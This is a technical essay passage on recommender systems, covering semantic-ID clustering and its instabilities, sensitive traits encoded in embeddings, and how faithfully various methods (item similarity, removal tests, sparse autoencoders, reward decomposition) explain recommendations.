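OneRec also clusters the videos in each user's history. A history can reach 100,000 videos, and in the long-term part the system replaces each video with the representative of its cluster. Some of the model's input about a person therefore describes these representatives instead of the videos they replaced.

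### Two rounds by hand

In a small example, six videos, A to F, have two-dimensional embeddings, and each round of grouping uses two codes. In the first round, k-means puts A, B and C in group 1, with its centre at (2, 2), and D, E and F in group 2, with its centre at (6, 2). Subtracting each video's group centre from its embedding gives its residual. The second round groups the residuals around (0, −1) and (0, 2).

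| Video | Embedding | First code | Residual | Second code | Semantic ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1-1 |
| B | (2, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1-1 |
| C | (3, 4) | 1 | (1, 2) | 2 | 1-2 |
| D | (5, 4) | 2 | (−1, 2) | 2 | 2-2 |
| E | (6, 1) | 2 | (0, −1) | 1 | 2-1 |
| F | (7, 1) | 2 | (1, −1) | 1 | 2-1 |

A and B now have the same ID, as do E and F. Engineers call this a *collision*. A third round with three codes would separate the items in each pair.

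C and D have a different problem. They are each other's nearest neighbours but differ in the first code, which marks the broadest grouping. With three first-round codes instead of two, k-means would put C and D in a group of their own. The number of codes therefore determined whether the two videos were grouped together, without anyone judging whether they are of the same kind.

### Borders that move when the words do

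Wang and Li (2026), in *Understanding Semantic IDs*, tested how stable such borders are. They changed only the order of the facts in Amazon product descriptions, such as putting the title before the text instead of after it. The embeddings barely changed (average similarity was about 0.99), but across eight ways of making semantic IDs and three product categories, 38.4% of items received a different ID. For residual k-means, the method OneRec uses, the figure was 17.5% to 29.3%.

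They also compared each item's ten nearest neighbours before and after the conversion to codes. On average, only 32.2% of the original neighbours were still in the top ten. The replacements were usually other nearby items, so the codes preserved the broad layout but not the detail of which items were closest.

That detail matters because a generative recommender writes an item's ID one code at a time and drops the less likely beginnings as it goes, which removes every item whose ID starts with them. Wang and Li traced this process in TIGER, an early generative recommender, and found that 29.9% of the correct items that were plausible recommendations at the start were still available after the last code. If C and D lay on opposite sides of such a border, a user might see one and never the other for reasons unrelated to the user or the videos.

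The codes still carry information. *SIDScope* (Ding, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used the IDs of 12,101 beauty products to pick 100 candidates per user, choosing products whose IDs began with the same codes as those in the user's history. With IDs from GRID, an open-source toolkit, the candidates included the user's next item 13.2% of the time. Shuffling the IDs among products of similar popularity reduced this to 1.9%, while picking the most popular products gave 6.9%. On musical instruments, IDs from another method scored 18.8%, compared with 6.2% for shuffled IDs and 25.3% for picking the most popular products.

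The coding method affects which similarities are kept. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several methods in *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* A method that splits each embedding into blocks and codes each block separately kept the most neighbours on all four datasets, but residual k-means was generally better at keeping the closest neighbours in order.

### When two items share an ID

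Collisions are common in some catalogues and rare in others. With residual k-means, Zhang and colleagues found that 15.7% to 30.5% of items shared an ID with at least one other item, and one ID covered 65 Yelp businesses. Their four-code IDs allow 4.3 billion combinations and their largest catalogue had 47,593 items, so a shortage of codes wasn't the cause. Both the method and the quality of the items' text affected the rate. Ding and colleagues found that on the same beauty products, 20.5% of items shared an ID under GRID, 7.0% under a second method and less than 0.1% under a third. Chen and colleagues found rates of only 1.3% to 2.5% in tests on games and short videos.

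A model that scores IDs gives the same score to all items that share an ID (*Gryphon*, 2026), so the system needs another way to choose between them. Ju, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, compared adding an extra number to make each ID unique with picking an item at random, and found little difference in accuracy. Ding and colleagues tried picking the most popular item. In one test, the recommender hit the right item 5.8% of the time with this rule, compared with 3.4% when they counted only IDs that belonged to a single item. A user may therefore see one such item instead of another because of a random draw or a popularity count.

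Collisions also distort published results. Many papers count a recommendation as correct if the model outputs the right ID, even if several items share it. In the worst case Zhang and colleagues found, this count gave a hit rate of 13.3%, while the rate for actual items was 6.5%. Residual k-means ranked first of four methods on three datasets by the usual count and last after correction for collisions.

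Other common measures of quality are weak evidence of how well a system recommends. Kuaishou reports that its codes reconstruct the original embeddings with 25% less error than a neural alternative, and that it uses all 8,192 codes in every round, more evenly than the alternative does. But Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.02) between how evenly a system uses its first-round codes and how well it ranks items. *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation* (2026) also warns that reconstruction error may not track recommendation quality. Kuaishou's live tests are much better evidence for its system than its reconstruction and code-use figures.

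### Stale codes

If the codes reflect behaviour, they go out of date as behaviour changes. Baikalov, Bagautdinov and Muravyov (2026), in *Mitigating Collaborative Semantic ID Staleness in Generative Retrieval*, measured this effect on short videos from the Russian platform VK. When they updated a recommender with recent data but kept its old codes, its top 500 candidates included 35.1% of the videos that users later interacted with. When they also rebuilt the codes, the candidates included 41.0%.

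Rebuilding the IDs isn't enough, because k-means numbers its groups arbitrarily. Code 17 may stand for cooking in one version and football in the next, while the recommender still treats it as cooking. Baikalov and colleagues solved this by matching each new code to the old code that shared the most items with it. Without the matching, rebuilt IDs did slightly worse than stale ones on two of three datasets.

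Ding and colleagues examined another refresh, which gave IDs to 275 products that had lacked them and changed 23.6% of existing IDs. The old model still recommended none of the 275 correctly. After further training, it placed 12.0% to 12.7% of them in the top 20. Anyone comparing a platform's IDs from two dates would need to know whether the platform had reassigned them in between.

### Traits that nobody entered

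Embeddings can also encode traits that engineers left out of a model's inputs. Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) at Spotify studied a production podcast recommendation model in *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias in Latent Factor Recommendation Algorithms*. They found significant associations between podcast genres and users' gender in the embeddings, and the associations remained significant when they removed gender from the inputs. This is probably because, if men and women listen to somewhat different podcasts, a model that groups people with similar histories will also group them partly by gender. A podcast's embedding can then lie closer to one group of listeners than to the other.

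Other models often take these embeddings as inputs, so the association can spread to products whose engineers never handled gender data. OneRec receives users' age and gender directly, but the Spotify result suggests that removing those inputs alone would not stop the model from learning these traits.

Outsiders may be able to recover such traits. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reviews earlier work in which attackers trained classifiers to infer private attributes from recommenders' user embeddings. Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested mixing random films into each person's recommendations as a defence. This made users' gender harder to infer but lowered the quality of the recommendations.

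Less is known about how much of this semantic IDs retain. *OptST* (2026), which proposes a new way to make them, warns against treating the codes as anonymised. It doesn't test whether the codes work equally well for different groups, because the public datasets don't record protected traits.

### How unsupervised is it?

K-means is unsupervised in the narrow sense that nobody specifies which groups it should find. But people at Kuaishou chose the content features, the definition of a positive click, the rule for making pairs, the temperature, and the three rounds of 8,192 codes. Researchers often choose such settings by checking how well the finished system predicts recorded clicks, which then serve as labels. Ju and colleagues, for example, found that the right item appeared in the top ten 6.4% of the time with three codes per beauty product and 6.0% with five, although five codes hold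 more information about each product.

A harder problem is that the pairs depend largely on what the previous recommender showed, because two videos can become a pair only if the same people saw both. Suppose that recommender often showed knife-sharpening videos to people who watched cooking videos. Some would click on both, the pair would enter the training data, and the new system would place the two topics closer together and show them together more often. OptST warns of such self-reinforcing loops, and Baikalov and colleagues list changes in the logging policy among the reasons that patterns in the data shift.

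YouTube's reward-trained model uses importance weights to correct for which items the old recommender showed, but OneRec's contrastive loss has no such correction. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) adjusts for how often each item appears overall, but not for how often the old recommender showed two items to the same person.

Engineers could make the codes from content alone, but this makes recommendations less accurate on some platforms. In the VK test, content-only IDs found 29.6% of the videos users went on to interact with, compared with 35.1% for behaviour-based IDs, even when those were stale. Chen and colleagues found more mixed results. Most methods that added behaviour did worse than TIGER's content-only codes on video games, but several did better on short videos and Yelp. Where behaviour helps, tests on recorded clicks can't show how much of the gain reflects people's tastes and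 how much reflects what the old recommender tended to show them, because the old recommender also influenced the clicks in the test.

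## Explaining recommendations that rest on learned similarity

A recommender that works by similarity shows a video because the video's embedding lies close to the user's. Telling the user that the two embeddings are close is faithful, since moving either one would change the result, but few people could use that explanation. A useful explanation has to connect the closeness to something the user recognises, such as a film they watched or a genre they like, and any way of doing this can leave out the actual cause of the recommendation.

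### Why a single coordinate has no meaning

The most direct approach would be to name each coordinate of an embedding. In the earlier example, the user is at (0.8, 0.6), and items A, B and C are at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose an engineer sees that comedies tend to have a high first coordinate and labels it "comedy". The user's 0.8 then looks like a strong taste for comedy.

Rotating every user and item embedding by the same 53 degrees turns (x, y) into (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

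| | Before | After | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | | |
| A | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The scores stay the same because rotation changes neither the lengths of the lists nor the angles between them. But the user's "comedy" value has fallen from 0.8 to 0.

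Matrix factorisation is a standard method that learns user and item embeddings whose dot products reproduce recorded behaviour. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) note that any rotation of a finished solution fits the data equally well. Training therefore does not favour coordinates that match human categories.

### "Because you watched X"

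Rotation doesn't change the distances between items, so an explanation can use those instead. To produce "because you watched X", a system can compare the recommended film with each film in the user's history and name the closest. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the dot product after scaling each film's vector to length 1. The user can check that they did watch X and judge whether the two films are alike. However, the recommender chose the film by comparing it with the user, not with X.

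An explanation based on item similarity can change even when the recommender's scores don't. Suppose a user has watched A and B, and the system recommends C. The cosine similarity of C is 0.8 with B and 0.6 with A, so the system gives B as the reason. If we double the first coordinate of every item vector and halve it for every user vector, all the user-item scores stay the same, but C's similarity is now 0.55 with B and 0.83 with A, so the system gives A as the reason instead.

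Whether training leaves room for such rescaling depends on the penalty that engineers usually add on large numbers to keep a model from fitting noise. Steck and colleagues, who work at Netflix, show that one common penalty permits any such rescaling, while another fixes the similarities between items. In an extreme case of the first penalty, one valid rescaling makes every item similar only to itself. *Top-N recommendations from expressive recommender systems* (2015) explains that training without any penalty leaves even more freedom. Steck and colleagues prove their result only for linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

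The recommendation may also depend on chance. In *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021) trained the same matrix factorisation models ten times on the same data, changing only the random starting values. Across three methods and five datasets, the overlap between the resulting top-ten lists (shared items divided by distinct items across both lists) ranged from 0.05 to 0.78, or roughly one to nine shared items out of ten. "Because you watched X" might describe the deployed model correctly even though a model from another training run would have recommended something else to the same person.

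### Removing items from the history

A more faithful explanation identifies the past items whose removal would change the result. For example, if a user has watched X, Y and Z, and the recommender ranks film P above film Q, the explanation identifies which of the watched films would have to be removed to reverse that ranking. In the version of matrix factorisation that Steck and colleagues study, the user's embedding is a sum of embeddings for the items they consumed, so each past item contributes separately to every score.

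| Film watched | Adds to P's score | Adds to Q's score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Total | **1.00** | 0.85 |

X contributes the most to P's score, but removing it still leaves P ahead of Q by 0.50 to 0.25. Removing Y puts Q ahead by 0.85 to 0.70, so Y is the reason the user sees P instead of Q.

In neural recommenders, items' contributions to a score don't simply add up, so researchers estimate them. SPINRec, introduced by Barkan, Schein and colleagues (2025) in *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration*, starts from another real user's history and moves in small steps to the history being explained. At each step it measures how strongly each item affects the score, and the sum of these effects divides the difference between the two users' scores among the items. SPINRec can also credit films that the other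 user watched and this user did not. Not having watched a film may be part of the cause of a recommendation, which an explanation of the form "because you watched X" cannot express.

Barkan and colleagues then removed the four history items that each explanation method ranked highest and checked whether the user's top recommendation was still in the top five. The less often it was, the more the items found by that method mattered.

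| Dataset | Recommender | Cosine similarity | SPINRec | Weakest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M (films) | Matrix factorisation | 94.5% | 91.1% | 99.4% |
| | Variational autoencoder | 90.6% | 68.7% | 97.8% |
| | Neural collaborative filtering | 76.2% | 63.7% | 93.0% |
| Yahoo! Music | Matrix factorisation | 58.6% | 45.8% | 75.4% |
| | Variational autoencoder | 67.1% | 49.8% | 80.4% |
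| | Neural collaborative filtering | 63.9% | 45.5% | 75.5% |

SPINRec leads partly because it generates several candidate explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a test of this kind. Even so, cosine similarity, the method behind a typical "because you watched X", did clearly worse in all six cases. No method did well with matrix factorisation on MovieLens, where the recommended film usually stayed in the top five whichever four items the researchers removed.

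A likely reason is redundancy. If someone has watched six space operas, removing any one of them changes little, because the other five support the same recommendation. In that MovieLens test, SPINRec's four films alone reproduced 88% of the original score, while removing them left 94% of it. The 88% needs some caution, since the weakest method's four films also reproduced 68%. If redundancy is the reason, "You have watched many films like this" would be a more faithful explanation than naming one film.

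These tests remove items from the user's history but don't retrain the model, even though those items helped shape its embeddings. *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a stricter test that deletes the items named in the explanation from the training data, retrains the model and checks whether the recommendation disappears. This better approximates what would have happened if the user had never watched those items. But Gabbolini and colleagues' results suggest that a recommendation may also disappear after retraining on unchanged data, so the test needs that retraining as a comparison.

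### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

People sometimes want explanations other than past items. The eight users interviewed for *Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems* (Ahn, Wolter and colleagues, 2024) thought about recommendations in terms of topics and categories, such as health or politics. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (Datta, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2017) describes an early way to provide such explanations. The method predicts a film recommender's hidden coordinates from readable features and uses the predictions in place of the coordinates. Someone must supply the features in advance.

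A *sparse autoencoder* finds features first and leaves people to name them afterwards. It is a small neural network trained on the embeddings of a finished recommender. Its encoder turns an embedding x into a new list z, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′z + b′

Training sets the numbers in W, b, W′ and b′, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in z is the *activation* of one feature. Each feature also has a direction in the embedding space, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their activations. The standard loss is

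L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term is the sum of the activations multiplied by a setting λ (lambda), and it pushes most activations to zero.

Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild item C, at (0.6, 0.8), exactly from the first two features with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, or from the third alone with an activation of 1. The penalty favours the third feature because its activation of 1 is less than the other two's total of 1.4. A feature for that direction is useful if many items lie along it. Rotating all the embeddings would rotate the feature directions too and leave the activations unchanged, whereas the values of single coordinates would change.

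A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which shortens explanations but makes them less faithful to the recommender. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 2,048 features on a film recommender that represents each step of a user's history with 64 numbers. At λ = 0.1, about 102 features were active at a time, too many for a readable explanation. Substituting the rebuilt numbers for the originals barely affected accuracy, with the user's next film in the top ten 17.2% of the time, compared with 17.4% before. At λ = 0.3, only nine features were active, but the figure fell to 15.6%, so an explanation based on them would describe a noticeably different recommender.

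Other teams enforce sparsity differently. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the eight largest of 1,024 activations and set the rest to zero. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, combine the penalty on activations with a second one that applies when a feature is active more or less often than a target rate ρ (rho). If p is the feature's actual rate, this second penalty is

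ρ log(ρ/p) + (1 − ρ) log[(1 − ρ)/(1 − p)]

With a target of 5%, it is zero for a feature active 5% of the time and about 0.5 for one active half the time.

### Preserving the recommender's scores

A small reconstruction error can change a recommendation. Suppose an autoencoder rebuilds item C as (0.48, 0.96) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The squared error is 0.04, but C's score with the example user remains 0.96. If it rebuilds C as (0.44, 0.68), the squared error is again 0.04, but the score drops to 0.76 and C now ranks below A.

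Arviv and colleagues therefore added the recommender's own predictions to the loss. They pass the rebuilt user and item embeddings through the original scoring function, which stays frozen, and compare the result with the original score:

L = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β × average of (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalties

Here e and ẽ are the original and rebuilt embeddings, ŷ and ỹ are the original and rebuilt scores, and α and β set the weight of each term. The average runs over a random sample of user-item pairs.

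Without the score term (β = 0), the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the original top-30 lists poorly. Raising β improved the match, with diminishing returns. The measured similarity among each feature's top items was highest at intermediate values of β, so the autoencoder that best reproduced the original lists did not have the easiest features to interpret.

### How well the features match concepts

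Arviv and colleagues trained their autoencoders on two kinds of recommender, using data from MovieLens 1M and the music service Last.FM. The language model GPT-4.5 looked at the items that activated each feature most and gave the feature a label if it saw a common theme. The team then measured *purity*, the share of a feature's top items that carry the matching label in the dataset. These are the results for the top 50 items:

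| Concept | Matrix factorisation | Neural collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 100% | 66% |
| Horror | 100% | 96% |
| Science fiction | 100% | 64% |
| Action | 60% | No feature found |
| Crime | 52% | 48% |
| Metal (music) | 92% | 82% |
| Country (music) | 56% | 40% |

One feature in each system responded to popularity instead of content, so "We showed you this because it is popular" would sometimes be a faithful explanation.

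Purity covers only the items that activate a feature most, so a comedy feature can have 100% purity even if most comedies don't activate it. Klenitskiy and colleagues also measured what share of a genre's films activate the feature that best matches it. The share was 89% for horror but only 44% for action and 37% for drama, so a feature labelled "action" may represent a narrower kind of action film. Across all genres, the average correlation between a genre and its best feature was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single number in the original network. The autoencoder also found features for Star Wars films, Japanese animation and films from the 1980s, though no one had specified these categories.

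Wang and colleagues tested labels more broadly, on four recommenders and four datasets. A language model described each feature from five examples, and the team checked whether the description predicted which new cases would activate the feature. For each recommender, 63 to 227 of the 672 to 1,024 descriptions passed at 80% accuracy. Three experts gave a sample of those that passed an average rating of 3.89 out of 4, but that rating excludes the majority of descriptions, which failed.

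### Steering tests

If a feature affects recommendations, changing its activation should change what the system recommends. Researchers call this intervention *steering*. Klenitskiy and colleagues steered five genre features, and in every case the genre's share of recommendations rose steadily with the activation. Moderate changes usually reduced accuracy by less than 10%, while large ones could reduce it severely. Raising the fantasy feature also brought in more adventure films, so a feature may not isolate one concept even when steering it has the intended effect.

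They compared the autoencoder with a simpler supervised method, which trains a classifier on genre labels and steers along the direction it finds. The classifier's directions matched the genres better, with an average correlation of 0.7, and steered about as well. Someone who already knows which concept to test may not need an autoencoder, whose advantage is finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

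When Wang and colleagues multiplied features' activations by ten, the share of MovieLens cases with the matching concept in the top ten rose from 35.7% to 47.5%, while other concepts hardly changed. However, the autoencoder itself altered some recommenders substantially. On Last.FM data, replacing one recommender's embeddings with the autoencoder's reconstructions lowered a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.158 to 0.121 before any steering.

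A more recent experiment had much weaker results. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, found six features in an Amazon Fashion recommender that a language model associated with women's clothing. Increasing their activations by half raised the share of women's products from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. They describe this as causal evidence for a controllable gender axis. But the test covered 50 users and didn't include changes to six randomly chosen features, so it is hard to tell whether these six affect the share of women's products more than any others would.

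Steering also shows that a faithful explanation can mislead. Arviv and colleagues moved Bob Dylan into the top 30 for listeners who mainly play metal, pop or electronic music by editing one feature in his embedding. "Because you like metal" might then correctly describe why the edited system recommends Dylan but give listeners the wrong idea about his music.

### Can a semantic ID give the reason?

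In generative recommenders, the first code of an item's semantic ID could also give a readable reason for a recommendation, because it marks the item's broadest group. If most items in a group are cooking videos, the system could explain a recommendation as "we picked something from cooking".

Unlike a label added afterwards, the first code is part of how the model reaches its recommendation. But it is also part of the recommendation itself, and it doesn't explain why the model chose that group for this user. The top-ranked video may not even come from the most probable group. In the earlier example with six videos, suppose the model gives group 1 a probability of 0.6 and group 2 a probability of 0.4. It splits group 1's probability equally between IDs 1-1 and 1-2, which get 0.30 each, and gives 90% of group 2's probability to ID 2-2, which gets 0.36. Video D, with ID 2-2, therefore ranks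 first even though its group was less probable.

The groups may also be hard to name, because their boundaries can shift with the wording of item descriptions or the number of codes. Wang and colleagues report that earlier work on semantic IDs found a mismatch between the codes and patterns in users' behaviour. A first code could still support a modest explanation if people agree on what its group contains and blocking the group changes the recommendation. Replacing or removing the user's past items from that group would then test whether those items caused the model to choose the group.

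### A removal test with a comparison

The same basic test works for past items and named features:

1. Record the recommended item's position in the list.
2. Remove the past items that the explanation names, or set the named feature to zero. Then run the whole recommender again, including retrieval.
3. Restore everything, remove the same number of past items or active features at random, and run it again. Repeat this many times.
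4. Compare how often the item drops out of the list in the two cases.

Suppose removing the named items displaces the recommendation in 30% of cases. If removing random items does so in only 5%, the named items are important to the recommendation, but if it does so in 28%, the explanation adds almost nothing. For features, both the named and the random removals should start from the rebuilt embedding, because rebuilding alone may change the ranking.

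Barkan and colleagues' tables don't include random removal. Their weakest method gives a rough idea of how random removal might perform, although its choices were not random. For matrix factorisation on MovieLens, removing the four films the weakest method chose pushed the recommendation out of the top five in 0.6% of cases, compared with 5.5% for cosine similarity and 8.9% for SPINRec. The better methods seem to find films that matter more, but removing those films still rarely pushes the recommendation out of the top five.

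### When the label is only plausible

A sceptic could accept all these tests and still object to the features' names. Setting a feature to zero shows whether it matters, but doesn't test whether "horror" is the right word for it. People and language models can find a theme in almost any list, and a convincing name may serve the platform more than the user. Nunes and Jannach (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, note that explanations can help people make better decisions or persuade them towards a particular choice.

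The objection is strongest when the same items both suggest a label and confirm it. Arviv and colleagues had GPT-4.5 name features from their top items, then used purity to measure how well the names fitted top items. Alfasi and colleagues found a feature with a clear "women's apparel" label, although the products that activated it were scattered widely across the embedding space. They treat label quality and closeness in that space as separate properties, and acknowledge that the language model's biases may affect the labels.

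A fairer test would use items that the labeller never saw. People would first decide which are horror films, without seeing any activations. The feature should respond to most of those films and few others, and setting it to zero should make them fall in the rankings more than other films. Klenitskiy and colleagues come fairly close to this test for science fiction, because they used the dataset's own genre labels to measure both how well the feature matched the genre and how steering it affected recommendations. The evidence for the women's fashion features is much weaker.

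Even a label that passes could leave out part of the cause. Alfasi and colleagues gave their language model only product names and categories, so it could describe the products but not who buys them. As the Spotify study found, embeddings can also reflect users' gender. A feature might therefore respond both to romance films and to films that women tend to watch, and a labeller given only the titles would call it "romance". To check for this, an auditor would need to compare the feature's activations across groups of users as well as across genres.

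## Explaining recommendations chosen for their later effects

In the earlier example, a policy that maximises return shows item B, although the user is more likely to click A, because the predicted later reward is higher after B. "You will probably like this" therefore does not explain why the policy chose B over A.

### The case for naming the future

The argument that a faithful explanation must mention this expectation has four premises:

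1. An explanation is faithful only if changing what it names would change the result.
2. The policy ranks items by their immediate reward plus their discounted later reward.
3. On immediate reward alone, B loses to A by 0.4 to 0.6. B leads only while its expected later reward stays above about 0.72.
4. That later reward is a forecast of what the user will do after seeing B, which the company's reward turns into a number.

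If all four conditions hold, an explanation of why the user sees B instead of A must include the expected later behaviour and the reward the company assigns to it.

A recommendation chosen for its later effects could still be explained by the user's past, because the forecast of those effects depends on the user's history. Removing an item from that history may lower the forecast enough that the system would recommend something else. *CALMRec* (Zhan, 2026) builds explanations this way. Its score for an item includes a prediction of the user's immediate response and a learned estimate of long-term value. The system deletes one piece of evidence about the user, such as an interest in budget outdoor gear, and recomputes the whole score. The explanation may cite only evidence whose deletion lowers the score. If no evidence qualifies, the user gets a plain description of the item.

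An explanation like this passes the removal test but can still mislead. Suppose deleting the outdoor-gear evidence lowers the score by 0.30, with 0.05 from the immediate part and 0.25 from the long-term part. "Because you like budget outdoor gear" then gives a real cause, but most users would take it to mean that the item suits them now, when most of the effect comes from what the system predicts they will do later. Since the score is the sum of the two parts, the same deletion could show how much each one drops. Zhan evaluated CALMRec on simulated users, so how real people would interpret its explanations is unknown.

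### Podcasts that people keep listening to

Spotify has deployed a system that makes choices like the one between A and B. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) found that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. Their system takes the user's predicted immediate response to a show and adds how much listening now would change the forecast of their later listening to that show.

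Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying show P, and trying it would add 20 hours of listening over the next two months. Show Q has a 25% chance but would add only 4 hours. Recommending P would add 2 hours on average and recommending Q would add 1, so the system recommends P. In one live test, this approach raised listening time from recommendations by 81% over 60 days for the affected users.

Here a faithful explanation is easy to write, and users would probably be glad to have it: "People with similar tastes who try this show often keep listening." But Maystre and colleagues note that a first recommendation may be valuable only if later recommendations bring the show up again. The forecast therefore covers the system's behaviour as well as the listener's, and a fuller explanation would add "partly because we will keep showing it to you".

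The Spotify forecast is about the recommended show itself, but B's later reward could come from different videos. "This tends to lead to more viewing" would then describe a benefit to the platform that the user may not share. That is a reason to disclose the benefit, though it might also make a company reluctant to do so.

### Is it too much to tell a user?

There is little evidence on whether users want explanations of this kind, but what exists doesn't suggest they would dislike them. In a study for *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people looked at example explanations of an agent's behaviour. They preferred ones that covered its overall strategy and gave plenty of information. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) compared complete explanations with ones that gave only the differences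 from an alternative. People often preferred the complete ones, which were never worse, at least when they were of reasonable length. Neither study was about feeds, and users may feel quite differently about being told that an app expects them to stay longer. Still, someone who wouldn't enjoy hearing this might have good reason to know it, and a platform could show it only on request.

A stronger objection is that the forecasts are too uncertain to report. One recommendation has a tiny effect on months of behaviour, and Maystre and colleagues compare measuring it to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to lifetime health. The results also come late. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) points out that it takes 60 days to find out whether listeners stick with a new podcast. At Kuaishou, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Value Function Decomposition in Markov Recommendation Process* that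 value estimates mix randomness from the system's own experiments with randomness from users, who may skip an attractive video because something else caught their attention.

These are good reasons not to tell someone "you will watch nine more videos", but weak reasons to hide that the system acted on a forecast. If the system ranked B first because it estimated a later reward of 1.0, that estimate caused the recommendation even if the true figure is 0.5. The explanation can label the estimate as a forecast and indicate when the choice was close.

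The third objection is correct for many reward-trained policies, including OneRec's, which optimize only for the current item. For such a system the second premise is false, and a faithful explanation cites the score for the current video. Policies that do optimize for later rewards differ in how much weight they give them. Maystre and colleagues mention a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 and a product recommender with one of 0.9. A reward three recommendations away counts for 6% of its value in the first and 73% in the second. The argument therefore applies only to some feeds, and users can't tell which ones unless the platform discloses how far ahead its policy optimizes.

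### Splitting the value by type of reward

A single total such as 1.30 doesn't show what the system expects. *Reward decomposition* splits it into the types of reward that the engineers defined. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, write the expected return of action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c counts only rewards of type c. In their system, a separate neural network learns each Q_c, and the agent chooses the action with the highest sum. The explanation comes from the same numbers as the decision. To compare two actions, one subtracts their values type by type, which *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a reward difference explanation.

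Suppose the company in the example rewards later viewing and comments, and subtracts something when the user marks a video "not interested". The totals for A and B might then split as follows, with later rewards already discounted:

| Reward | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click now | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Later viewing | 0.30 | 0.85 | +0.55 |
| Later comments | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Later "not interested" | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
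| Total | 1.05 | 1.30 | +0.25 |

B is worse than A on three of the four rows, by 0.30 in total, but its advantage in later viewing outweighs these disadvantages. A *minimal sufficient explanation*, another method covered in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here that set contains only later viewing. The explanation could be worded as "We expect you to watch more after this video, although you are less likely to click it and slightly more likely to mark later videos 'not interested'."

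When the viewing would happen also matters. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the value by time step instead of by type. If most of B's 0.85 came from the next two videos, B might be the start of a short series. If the value were spread over the next forty videos, the user might want to know that before starting.

Anderson and colleagues tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no AI training, using an agent that chose targets in a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars for each type of reward, maps of which parts of the game influenced the agent's choices, both, or neither, and then described how the agent made decisions. Those who saw the reward bars gave significantly better descriptions than those who didn't, but only the group with both aids did clearly better than the group with neither.

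The bars also showed that the agent predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts, even though it seemed never to attack one when it had another option. It had taken some random actions while learning, and the losses from those actions remained in its estimates. Eight participants noticed this fault, all of whom had seen the bars. The agent learned with SARSA, the method that SlateQ used on YouTube. Reward bars for a feed could likewise show that B's estimated later viewing reflects what an older system used to show next.

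More information did not always help. At three of the fourteen decisions, the group with both aids was the worst at predicting the agent's next move and the group with neither was the best. The game had six types of reward, while X's ranker predicts fifteen actions, so showing the full set of bars for a feed like X's would probably overwhelm most people.

Another limit of reward decomposition is that it is exact only when the total reward is a sum of its parts. Kuaishou's P-Score is not a simple sum, so there may be no exact split to report. YouTube's REINFORCE model learns probabilities of showing videos and does not require a separate estimate of each video's later value. Engineers would have to train additional models to produce the bars, then check that those models were consistent with the policy.

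### Comparing the futures after two items

The user can't tell what would happen even from a value split by type. A later reward of 1.0 might stand for ten short clips worth 0.1 each or one long film worth 1.0. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can in general recover the expected future from the learned values afterwards. Their proof uses an agent with two possible first moves. Each leads by a different route to a reward of 2, so both moves have a value of 2, and that number doesn't show which route the agent expects to take.

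One solution is to record these expectations during training. Alongside each value, the system keeps a table of how often it expects to reach each later situation, with later visits counting for less. Every training step updates the table and the value by the same rule. To recover the value, multiply each situation's expected visits by its reward and add up the results.

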